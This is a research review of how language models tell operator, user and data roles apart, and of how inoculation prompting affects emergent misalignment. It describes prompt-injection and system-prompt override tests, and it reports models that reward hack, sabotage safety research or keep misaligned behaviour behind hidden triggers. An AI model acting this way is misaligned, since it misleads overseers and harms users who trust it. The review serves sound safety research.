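The markers are special tokens that only the chat software can produce. If a user types text that looks like a marker, the tokenizer turns it into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the author of any passage by finding the last marker before it and reading the role word. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), a transformer with only two layers could do this.

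Role tags are still a weak cue. The markers are the same for every role, so only one word distinguishes an operator's message from a user's. In a 400-token message, that word appears once, while the writing style and position in the prompt affect every token. By the √k rule, that repetition would amplify style and position by a factor of 20 in a linear model. A transformer can use the tag when processing any later token, but it has to learn to do so. The network first converts each token in the message into a list of numbers called an embedding, which doesn't depend on the message's role. The word "translate" has the same embedding in an operator's instruction as in a stranger's email.

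### Two proxies for authorship

A model can learn to resist unwanted instructions without learning who wrote them. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it to rank operators above users. They then tested it on prompts in which the operator told the model to refuse certain requests, adding a sentence that lifted this restriction to either the user's message or the operator's. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the operator's. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who wrote the sentence. Refusing wasn't clearly wrong in the operator's case, because a message that both imposes and lifts a restriction is hard to interpret.

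In their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. Each user message could be read either as data or as an instruction. For example, the operator might ask the model to classify a question as factual, opinion-based or hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. No training example contained a deliberate attempt to override the operator, so the model could not succeed in later tests by remembering what such attempts look like.

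The fine-tuned model kept to the operator's task much more reliably than the original. But it sometimes obeyed a user who asked it to check a sentence's grammar, even though the operator had given it a different task. Grammar checking resembled the tasks operators had set in the training data, and the researchers suspected that the model was using the type of task as a proxy for who had written the instruction.

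To test this, the researchers swapped the contents of the two roles. For example, the operator's message could contain the question about living forever, and the user's message the request to classify it. A model that relied on who wrote each message should have changed its response, but the outputs stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with responses that ignored the user's message, greatly improved the model's scores.

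The retrained model had another weakness. In the training data, the operator's message contained only the key instruction, but real system prompts often begin with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant." When the researchers put remarks like these before the key instruction, the model often followed the user instead. The remarks had much less effect when they came after it.

The researchers used a task where the operator asked whether the user's text contained a certain password, and the user's text was designed to make the model output a different word. Adding the first few general sentences cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. The meaning of these sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers also inserted blank filler. Finally, they kept the words and tags the same and changed only the position numbers, which encode each token's place in the sequence for a transformer.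 As the key instruction's position numbers moved away from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. This experiment is the most convincing of the three because it changed nothing else. The model had been using closeness to the start of the text as a proxy for the operator's authority.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes this proxy easy to learn. Language models are already good at marking the first few tokens of a text but have seen relatively little text with role tags.

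### A gap in the position numbers

The researchers could have continued to add training examples for each new proxy, but they expected this to become an endless cycle. They instead made the difference between the roles easier to detect by leaving a gap in the position numbers. If the last token of the operator's message has position k, the first token of the user's message normally has position k + 1. With a gap of size d, it has position

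k + 1 + d

and the numbering continues from there. Suppose the operator's message ends at position 8 and d is 512. The user's message then starts at 521 instead of 9, and a message of 100 tokens runs from 521 to 620. Every user token is at least 513 positions from every operator token. Within each message the tokens keep their order and spacing, so the model can still read them normally. It also trains with the gap, which gives it a chance to adapt.

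The tags already show where one message ends and the next begins, so the gap adds no information. It marks the same boundary in a way that affects every token in the user's message.

The table compares four ways of fine-tuning Llama on how often the model kept to the operator's task. The tests use messages collected from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, in which players try to get around a system prompt. "Trained tags" means that the researchers also trained the embeddings of the header markers:

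| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained tags | Position gap | Swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

Training the tags made little difference. The gap nearly doubled one score and raised two others by less. The drop from 90% to 85% could easily be chance, because that test has only 114 messages. With Google's Gemma-2-9b, the gap raised the two Tensor Trust scores from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. The Gandalf scores were already 99% and 100% without it.

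Swapped examples did at least as well as the gap on all four tests, and much better on two. When a designer knows which proxy a model has learned, examples that contradict it can therefore work better than the gap. The gap's advantage is that designers can use it without first identifying the proxy.

Starting from the data with swapped examples, the researchers compared two ways to counter the position proxy, the gap and extra training examples with general remarks before the key instruction. The extra examples reduced the problem, but the gap gave consistently better results with both Llama and Gemma.

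The gap barely reduced accuracy in ordinary use. When users gave correct or incorrect passwords, Llama's accuracy was 98% with ordinary fine-tuning, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512. Gemma's stayed at 100%. The gap also didn't make the models' responses to ordinary requests differ more from the original models' than ordinary fine-tuning did.

A fixed gap may work less well in long conversations. The opening words of a 1,000-token user message are about 1,000 positions away from the model's answer, while in a conversation with a short message, the operator's instructions might be only 600 positions away. The model then can't distinguish the roles by distance alone and has to detect where the numbering jumps. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) objects more generally that a position number encodes a token's location, not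 its author, so a model can use it to infer the author but isn't guaranteed to be right.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

Another approach is to mark the role in each token's embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotate those of data by 90 degrees. They split the numbers in an embedding into pairs and change each pair by the rule

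(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

A token with the embedding (3, 1) keeps it in an instruction but gets (−1, 3) in data. Both versions have the same length, √10, since 3² + 1² = (−1)² + 3². They are at right angles, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A four-dimensional embedding such as (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). All data tokens rotate in the same way, so the angles between them don't change, and what the model has learned about how words relate to each other remains available in rotated form.

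The rotation has no trainable parameters, so the model only has to learn how to use it. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and responses. They compared each model using the rotation with a standard version, which had special tokens around the instructions and data and a prompt explaining which was which. The standard versions therefore received the same information about roles in another form.

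The researchers measured separation by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores high if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. The test has 9,160 prompts. Because the inserted words are the same in both places, a model can't score well just by recognizing suspicious wording.

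The rotation raised every model's separation score, by amounts ranging from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B. The models were about as useful as before, except that Mistral did worse on one of two usefulness measures. Of the angles tried on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the highest score, 71.4%, which is still well short of perfect separation. The score fell steadily at smaller and larger angles.

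The rotation also affected how often the models followed the inserted instructions. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model trained with the rotation the inserted instructions unrotated, but still in the data part. The model followed them almost twice as often as when they were rotated. Its weights and the words of the prompt were the same, so the rotation must have been part of what had kept it from following them.

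### The learned offset

An earlier method, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), adds a vector to each token's embedding instead of rotating it. Each token has one of four role levels, and the model learns a separate vector for each level during fine-tuning. If the vector for data were (0.5, −0.2), a data token with the embedding (3, 1) would become (3.5, 0.8).

This offset gives the model the same information about roles at every token as the rotation does. Yet in Zverev and colleagues' experiments, it did not consistently improve separation over the standard models, so the form of the marker must have mattered as well as its presence.

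The models' internal activity hints at the reason. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier learned to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With either the offset or the rotation, the classifier was perfect at the input. In later layers, accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with the offset but stayed the highest of all the versions with the rotation. This may be because the offset moves every data token in the same direction, so later layers can lose the role by ignoring that direction. The rotation moves each token differently and affects every pair of numbers, which may make the role harder to lose.

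The two methods differ in more than their geometry, which weakens the comparison. The rotation is large and fixed, while the offset is learned and could end up small. The poorer results with small angles suggest that size matters. Testing a large, fixed offset would show whether rotation itself has an advantage.

On Qwen3-8B, the offset did better than the rotation on three of four tests in which users tried to override the operator. Across all six models, though, the rotation gave better average results on most such tests. It also lowered the average failure rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on a test with unwanted instructions in documents.

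Both methods require software to assign each token's role in advance. An email program can label the user's request as an instruction and every incoming message as data. This is harder in an ordinary chat, where a user might put an email and a request to summarize it in the same message. Zverev and colleagues tested only two roles and single exchanges, and their largest model was small by current standards.

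*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* seems too generous in describing the rotation method as exactly the kind of separation the paper's theory requires. The theory calls for a role marker that every layer preserves and nothing in the network can change. The rotation happens once, before the first layer, and whether later layers preserve it depends on training.

### Which cues newer models follow

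Later studies of larger models have also found that tags compete with other cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read roles from the internal activity of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The training data was identical web text inside different tags, so that only the tags could distinguish the roles. When they put real users' messages inside the tags for tool output, such as a retrieved web page, the classifiers still assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to "user" and no more than 20% to "tool", so the writing style influenced the activity more than the tag did.

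Position had a similar effect on the operator's role. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a classifier gave untagged text at the very start of a prompt a nearly 100% probability of being "system" text. It gave correctly tagged system text that started at token 100 a probability of about 5%. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in Llama, though Ye and colleagues ran the position test on only one model. A classifier shows what information is present in a model, not how the model uses it. When a system instruction and a user instruction conflicted, the classifier's output scored 0.74 at predicting which one gpt-oss-20b would follow, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

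Behavioural tests show that models don't all favour the start of a prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, conflicting instructions about harmless tasks such as naming fields in a file. They kept the wording fixed and changed only the position, the role tag or a written label. Counting only replies that followed one of the instructions, they found that:

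- when both instructions were in the same message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time;
- when they were in separate messages, the first one won only 23% to 63% of the time.

When an operator's instruction at the start of the prompt conflicted with later messages, the Qwen 3 models followed it in 6% to 17% of cases and the Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76% of cases. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to rank system messages above user messages, which may explain the difference, although the model families also use different chat formats.

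Position can evidently act as a proxy in either direction, depending on the training data. Wang and colleagues' model learned its position proxy from fine-tuning data in which the operator's instruction always came first. Ordinary conversations would teach a model the opposite habit, because later messages often correct earlier ones. This difference may explain why the Qwen results seem to contradict theirs.

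Laddha and colleagues also compared the real system role with a written label. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction at the start of the prompt took precedence less often as a real system message than as a user message labelled as the operator's policy. The gap appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system tag itself may not have caused it, because the chat formats put tool descriptions in the same part of the prompt as the system message, so the instruction's surroundings changed along with its tag. The gap disappeared in tasks without tools that asked for a particular output format.

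Training a model to ignore one misleading cue can make it rely on another. Edelman and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial conversations, and it learned to identify who wrote a message from its content. After further training on examples with misleading content, the model instead relied on formatting that merely resembled the genuine markers. They found a similar problem in Qwen3.5-27B. After training with misleading content, it handled new examples of that kind very well but still failed most tests with misleading formatting. Training with misleading formatting gave no protection against misleading content. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern about fixing one proxy at a time.

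### A separate stream for each role

A more radical encoding gives each role its own sequence, which removes the need for tags. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read several streams in parallel, such as separate streams for the operator, the user and the model's own output. At each step, the model can use earlier tokens from every stream. Each stream has its own position numbers, starting from zero, and a learned vector that the model adds to every embedding in that stream.

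The researchers compared this format with a single sequence, using the same training data for both. That training data contained no attempts to override the operator. On one test with unwanted instructions in the data, the failure rate fell from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3-4B. On the Gandalf test, where users try to extract a secret, both models still failed more than 95% of the time.

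The improvement is surprising given the earlier results. The learned vector is the same kind of offset that brought no consistent gain in Zverev and colleagues' experiments. The position numbers do the opposite of Wang and colleagues' gap, since the operator's tenth token and the user's tenth token now share a number. Separate streams also change which tokens the model can use at each step, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Su and colleagues note that their models were small and trained on little data compared with commercial ones.

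## Training prompts that change what fine-tuning teaches

Developers can also change what a language model learns by adding a sentence to its training prompts while leaving the questions and target answers unchanged. This is encoding in a wider sense than rotating embeddings or moving position numbers. The added sentence supplies information that the examples lacked. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to limit emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

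### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. The training data had 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice on other subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. On a set of unrelated questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

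The effect depended on the text around the code. When the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, training on the same answers did not produce similar behaviour. The researchers suspect that apparent intent matters, because a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but writing it unasked and without warning looks malicious.

The format of the test questions also affected how often the models gave misaligned answers. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences that an "evil" model had produced, which often included numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned models gave the most misaligned answers when the questions began and ended with text like that in the training data. The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in JSON, a data format, or as a Python string. *Conditional misalignment*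 (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts evoking the coding context raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. Some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in the Python format. The questions were the same, so part of what these models had learned was tied to the form of a prompt.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting exploits this dependence on the training prompt. Developers edit the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, fine-tune the model on the original answers, and leave the request out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea independently and published their results in the same month, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

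In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Ambiance was a misleading cue in the training data, where every review that mentioned it scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. A training prompt might contain the review "Lovely room, good soup", labelled with the categories ambiance and food, with a target answer of 4. The inoculated version added the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The researchers then removed this sentence and ran a cue-conflict test on data where the correlation was reversed.

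The best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue. Sentences about the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, helped much less, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. When the researchers put the ambiance sentence back, the model relied more on the cue.

The method also worked on reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a hack.

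Tan and colleagues trained models on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Adding "You always speak in Spanish" during training produced a model that answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction to capitalize produced one that answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, including one that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt, so they had learned that narrow habit without the general misalignment.

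### Why the sentence works

The proposed explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A variant of the two-cue model makes this concrete. Let the strength of a trait be a single number with a training target of 1. On an example that includes the added sentence, the output is

e + g + c

where e is how strongly the sentence brings out the trait before training, g is a general tendency that applies to every prompt, and c is a tendency that applies only when the sentence is present. Both g and c start at zero. Gradient descent on squared error changes them by equal amounts, so each ends at (1 − e)/2. Without the sentence, only g remains:

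| Sentence added in training | e | Trait once the sentence is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Requests the trait | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Has nothing to do with the trait | 0 | 0.5 |

Restoring the sentence returns the output to 1. Real networks do not simply add up these tendencies, but this additive model predicts that a sentence should work better the more strongly it elicits the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth, which used Qwen-2-7B, no prompt elicited any reward hacking before training, yet the prompts that asked for it still worked much better than unrelated ones, so elicitation can't be the whole explanation.

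Tan and colleagues showed that a training prompt can work through an association the model has only just learned. They first trained a Qwen model to reply in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob." They then used the same prompt while fine-tuning the model on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" protected against learning to reply in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although it doesn't mention Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, whom the model associated with capitals, had a weaker effect.

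### Effects on the wanted behaviour

According to the two-tendency model, any fixed sentence should halve every trait it doesn't elicit, including the ones a developer wants. Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for such side effects in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which repeats seven earlier experiments with additional controls. In some of these experiments, irrelevant training prompts suppressed traits. In one, a model trained to answer playfully and in French did both much less when the researchers removed the inoculation prompt, although the prompt had mentioned only playfulness. Even training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another reduced emergent misalignment.

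These experiments used one random seed per result, and the pattern varied. When the answers were in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a prompt that was very similar to a successful one but did not mention errors in the code gave no protection. A fixed sentence may therefore cause the halving seen in the two-tendency model, but not reliably.

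Riché and Warncke tried to reduce the side effect by rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times. If each of n wordings has its own c, the general tendency ends at

g = (1 − e) · n/(n + 1)

When the prompt is worded in many ways, a wanted trait with e = 0 returns almost to 1, while an unwanted trait with e = 0.9 only rises from 0.05 to 0.1. Rewording restored the playful model's French in this way. But if the prompt hardly elicits the unwanted trait, rewording restores that trait too. This may explain why rewording removed most of the protection in several experiments on emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to elicit harmful advice before training, possibly because the models refused.

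### When the cue comes back

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may have learned little of the bad behaviour, or it may have learned to show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention by adding cues from the training data to otherwise ordinary questions. They call the result conditional misalignment. The table gives examples of the share of misaligned answers:

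| Intervention | Model and harmful data | Cue in the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4o, insecure code | Python string format | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing in 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | "Fishing trip" in place of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| Further training on 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o, insecure code | Python string format | Near 0% | 0.4% |
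| Legitimate reason in each request | GPT-4.1, insecure code | Similar reason | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1, answers in the persona of Hitler | Inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The effects differ greatly in size. Further training on ordinary chats left only a trace of misalignment, and stating a legitimate reason left GPT-4o with a misalignment rate of just 0.3% when the cue returned. But mixing in ordinary chats left a large effect that did not show up in answers to the standard questions.

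The persona experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without it, most models trained with this prompt never or almost never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The sentence "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, despite its opposite meaning. Results varied widely between seeds, and a differently worded inoculation prompt left a much narrower set of triggers.

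Harmless prompts could also act as triggers. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible reason why triggers are hard to guess. The prompts that most strongly revived a behaviour produced internal activity similar to that seen in training, and this similarity predicted revival better than similar wording did. Prompts that look unrelated to a developer may therefore produce similar activity in the model. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

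On its own, good behaviour under a neutral prompt is therefore weaker evidence that a training prompt stopped a model from learning something. A stronger case would include tests with the original prompt, with similar and opposite prompts, and with formats from the training data. It would also need a comparison model trained with an irrelevant sentence, to measure how much of the improvement came from changing the prompt. Inoculation can be useful even if the behaviour remains accessible, because most users will never type the trigger. It also doesn't always make the behaviour easier to elicit, since only two of six models in Wichers and colleagues' tests became more likely to follow requests for it.

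### Reinforcement learning

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the most realistic test of inoculation prompting. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that had loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and then became misaligned more broadly, even sabotaging safety research. When a system prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the reward hacking continued, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude.

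MacDiarmid and colleagues measured this reduction without the training prompt, so it doesn't show how the models would behave if the prompt returned. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why inoculation might still leave fewer triggers in this setting than in their own experiments. One is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it produced itself under the prompt. To imitate this, they trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions and, for comparison, on another model's. When the inoculation prompt returned, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt had no effect after training on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

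Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning, where they may have explained the exploits in harmless terms. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers and reasoning, the rate under the restored prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning. When they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers and the empty reasoning tags, the rate was 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the tags or a difference in the answers.

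Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result on open models have had mixed outcomes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to reward hack, but few became consistently misaligned, and inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the low misalignment rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about the technique.

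Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail and a hack would pass. Over five runs per condition, models trained with an inoculation prompt learned to hack but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

The researchers also tried giving the model the same message through about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. After training on these documents, but before reinforcement learning, the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Once it learned to hack, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents.

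Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association but cannot easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They did link reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, which the model had not connected with it before. Under the two-tendency model, another factor may be that an inoculation prompt is present in training and absent afterwards, so the trained model can use it as a cue for when to show the behaviour. A belief learned from documents is present at both times and offers no such cue. This could explain why the documents failed to help, but not why they made matters worse.

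### Controlling the trigger

In work from the second half of 2026, researchers have tried to control when the suppressed behaviour returns. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used datasets in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% showed only the wanted one. They paired the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and put the inoculation prompt on the rest. In all six set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average.

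Some of this gain came from repeating the clean examples. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained models on the same examples, equally often, but with the inoculation prompt on all of them. These models did better than standard inoculation and worse than the full method, so the choice of prompts also helped. In the full method, the clean examples don't have the inoculation prompt, so they show directly how the model should behave without it. In the two-tendency model, they push g towards 0 for the unwanted trait and towards 1 for the wanted one.

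Models fine-tuned with an English instruction to show an unwanted trait still showed it on request. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the instruction with a new token, which they trained to stand for the behaviour and removed before deployment. Users then have no simple phrase that brings the behaviour back. This worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the behaviour remains in the model, hidden behind inputs that users cannot reach.

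Misaligned behavior tied to a training prompt may also appear under other prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a made-up token marked a "quarantine" environment during training. Later prompts that mentioned a quarantine in ordinary English raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions and from 0.17 to 0.37 on another. Prompts that mentioned sandboxes or simulations had smaller effects.

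### From dispositions to proxy goals

Most of these experiments measure broad dispositions in language models, not the pursuit of a particular target. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", unlike goal misgeneralization. The restaurant reviews come closest to a proxy goal, though they show only a shortcut in a classifier. Two cues agreed in training, and a sentence changed which one the model followed when they conflicted.

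Unlike swapping colour channels or replacing digits with symbols, adding a sentence also adds meaning. Sentences about shoe size worked poorly, which shows that the meaning matters. Results from triggers with the opposite meaning suggest that the wording or general form matters too, but adding a sentence doesn't separate these effects from the effect of meaning as cleanly as re-encoding does.

A developer has to know the proxy in advance to write a useful inoculation prompt. Someone training a language-model agent on CoinRun could add "always run to the right-hand end" to its instructions and remove it after training. That might weaken the habit of running right, but the agent would still never have seen a coin anywhere else. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a similar limitation. Wichers and colleagues had found that inoculation made a model less likely to endorse users'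 wrong answers to arithmetic problems. But on a version of the task designed to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely rejected the user's false claim and gave the correct answer.

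## Encoding changes compared with other remedies

A designer who wants to prevent a proxy goal has three alternatives to changing the input encoding: changing the training situations, starting from a different pretrained model, or changing the training objective. Whether encoding changes are underused depends on what they can do that these alternatives can't.

### Training where the agent does worst

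The most direct remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. Such situations may be rare, and the designer may not know which they are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for them.

In one maze environment, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works about as well as "go to the cheese". Only levels with the cheese elsewhere separate the two goals. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share after deployment.

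Standard training maximizes the average reward, V, and usually stops slightly short of the maximum. Suppose it stops within ε of the best possible average, and that the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each separating level, so its average is at most α below the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training can end with an agent π that pursues the proxy goal and has

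V(π; training) ≥ best V − ε

V(π; deployment) < best V − βC

where pursuing the proxy can cost more than C in each separating level. If α and ε are 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 after deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. It leaves out whatever makes a network favour one goal over another, including the encoding.

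Minimax regret training aims at the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret in a level is

G(π; level) = best possible reward − reward of π

The reward shrinks by 0.1% with each step, so cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.98 to a perfect agent. An agent that waits in the corner gets nothing and has a regret of 0.98. A second program, the adversary, picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. According to the second theorem, if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

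V(π; D) ≥ best V − ε

for every mixture D of levels. The proof is short. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in any mixture. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could choose, and it depends on the reward being correct in them.

Searching for low reward instead of high regret doesn't work. When the adversary searched for low reward, usually about 80% of the levels it stored had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. No agent can learn anything from these blocked levels. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that searches for high regret discards them.

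In the corner maze, standard training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels separated the goals. Every version of regret training worked at 1%, and some worked below that. The best version edited promising levels to make similar ones and calculated the exact regret with a route-finding algorithm. It worked in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. In most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible reward, so the researchers also tested a version that estimated it from the highest reward the agent had received in a level. In a harder game with keys and chests, this version did worse than standard training, because the agent rarely did well enough by chance to make the estimate accurate.

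### Six channels for a dish

The same study directly compares changing the encoding with changing the levels. In a second maze, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and reaching either one ends the episode. The agent receives a stack of grids, with one marking the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six identical grids to make it more attractive as a proxy. The extra copies change only the encoding and add no information.

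With a single grid for the dish, even standard training was fairly resistant to the proxy goal when separating levels were rare. Extra copies of that grid made standard training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, but made little difference to regret training.

The two-cue model suggests why. With six copies of its grid, the dish contributes 6/7 of the output and the cheese 1/7. When the two are in different places, the output is 1/7 − 6/7, or about −0.71, so the model follows the dish. Only separating examples can raise the output above zero, and this takes about ten times as long if they make up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%. If the dish and the cheese have one grid each, the output starts at zero, and the first few separating examples move it towards the cheese.

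An encoding can therefore affect how much contrary evidence an agent needs, and regret training finds more of that evidence, so the two remedies could work together. This experiment is also some of the cleanest evidence that re-encoding can change an agent's goal, but it shows an encoding causing the problem. The researchers didn't test the corresponding remedy, giving the extra copies to the cheese.

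### A different pretrained model

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers build them on pretrained vision-language models. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of pretrained model affects which cue a robot follows.

Researchers trained several models on the same demonstrations of two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. A model could tell which task to do from either the instruction or the angle. The researchers then swapped the angles, so that each instruction appeared with the angle previously used for the other task.

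When the camera angles differed most, π0 attempted the task that matched the angle in 99% of these tests, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA generally made the results worse. With Qwen2.5-VL, the replacement with the highest average score on general benchmarks, the robot often followed the angle and rarely succeeded. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports a related result from three robot benchmarks, where a vision-language model's general ability poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot.

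SmolVLA had a low rate of pursuing the wrong task, but it also completed the instructed task in only 10% of the swapped tests. It usually failed without pursuing either task. A replacement model also differs in architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

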